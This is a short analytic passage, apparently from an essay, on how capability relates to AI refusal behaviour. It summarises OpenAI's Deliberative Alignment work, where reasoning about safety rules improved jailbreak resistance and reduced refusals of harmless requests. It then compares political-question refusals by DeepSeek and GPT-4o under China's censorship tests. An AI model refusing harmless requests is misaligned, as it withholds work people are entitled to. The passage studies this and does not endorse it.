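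In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to reason about the company's safety rules before answering. The models resisted jailbreaks better and also refused fewer harmless requests. Better reasoning made this safeguard work, so a company that had to meet a strict standard on both measures would have had another reason to improve its models' reasoning.

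A Chinese company can't pass the country's refusal test by making its model smarter, so it has to spend separately on censorship. DeepSeek refused far more of Pan and Xu's political questions than GPT-4o did, although both were among the strongest models of early 2025. A smarter model does help with the third question bank, because the model has to understand a question about Chinese history well enough to tell whether it is permitted.
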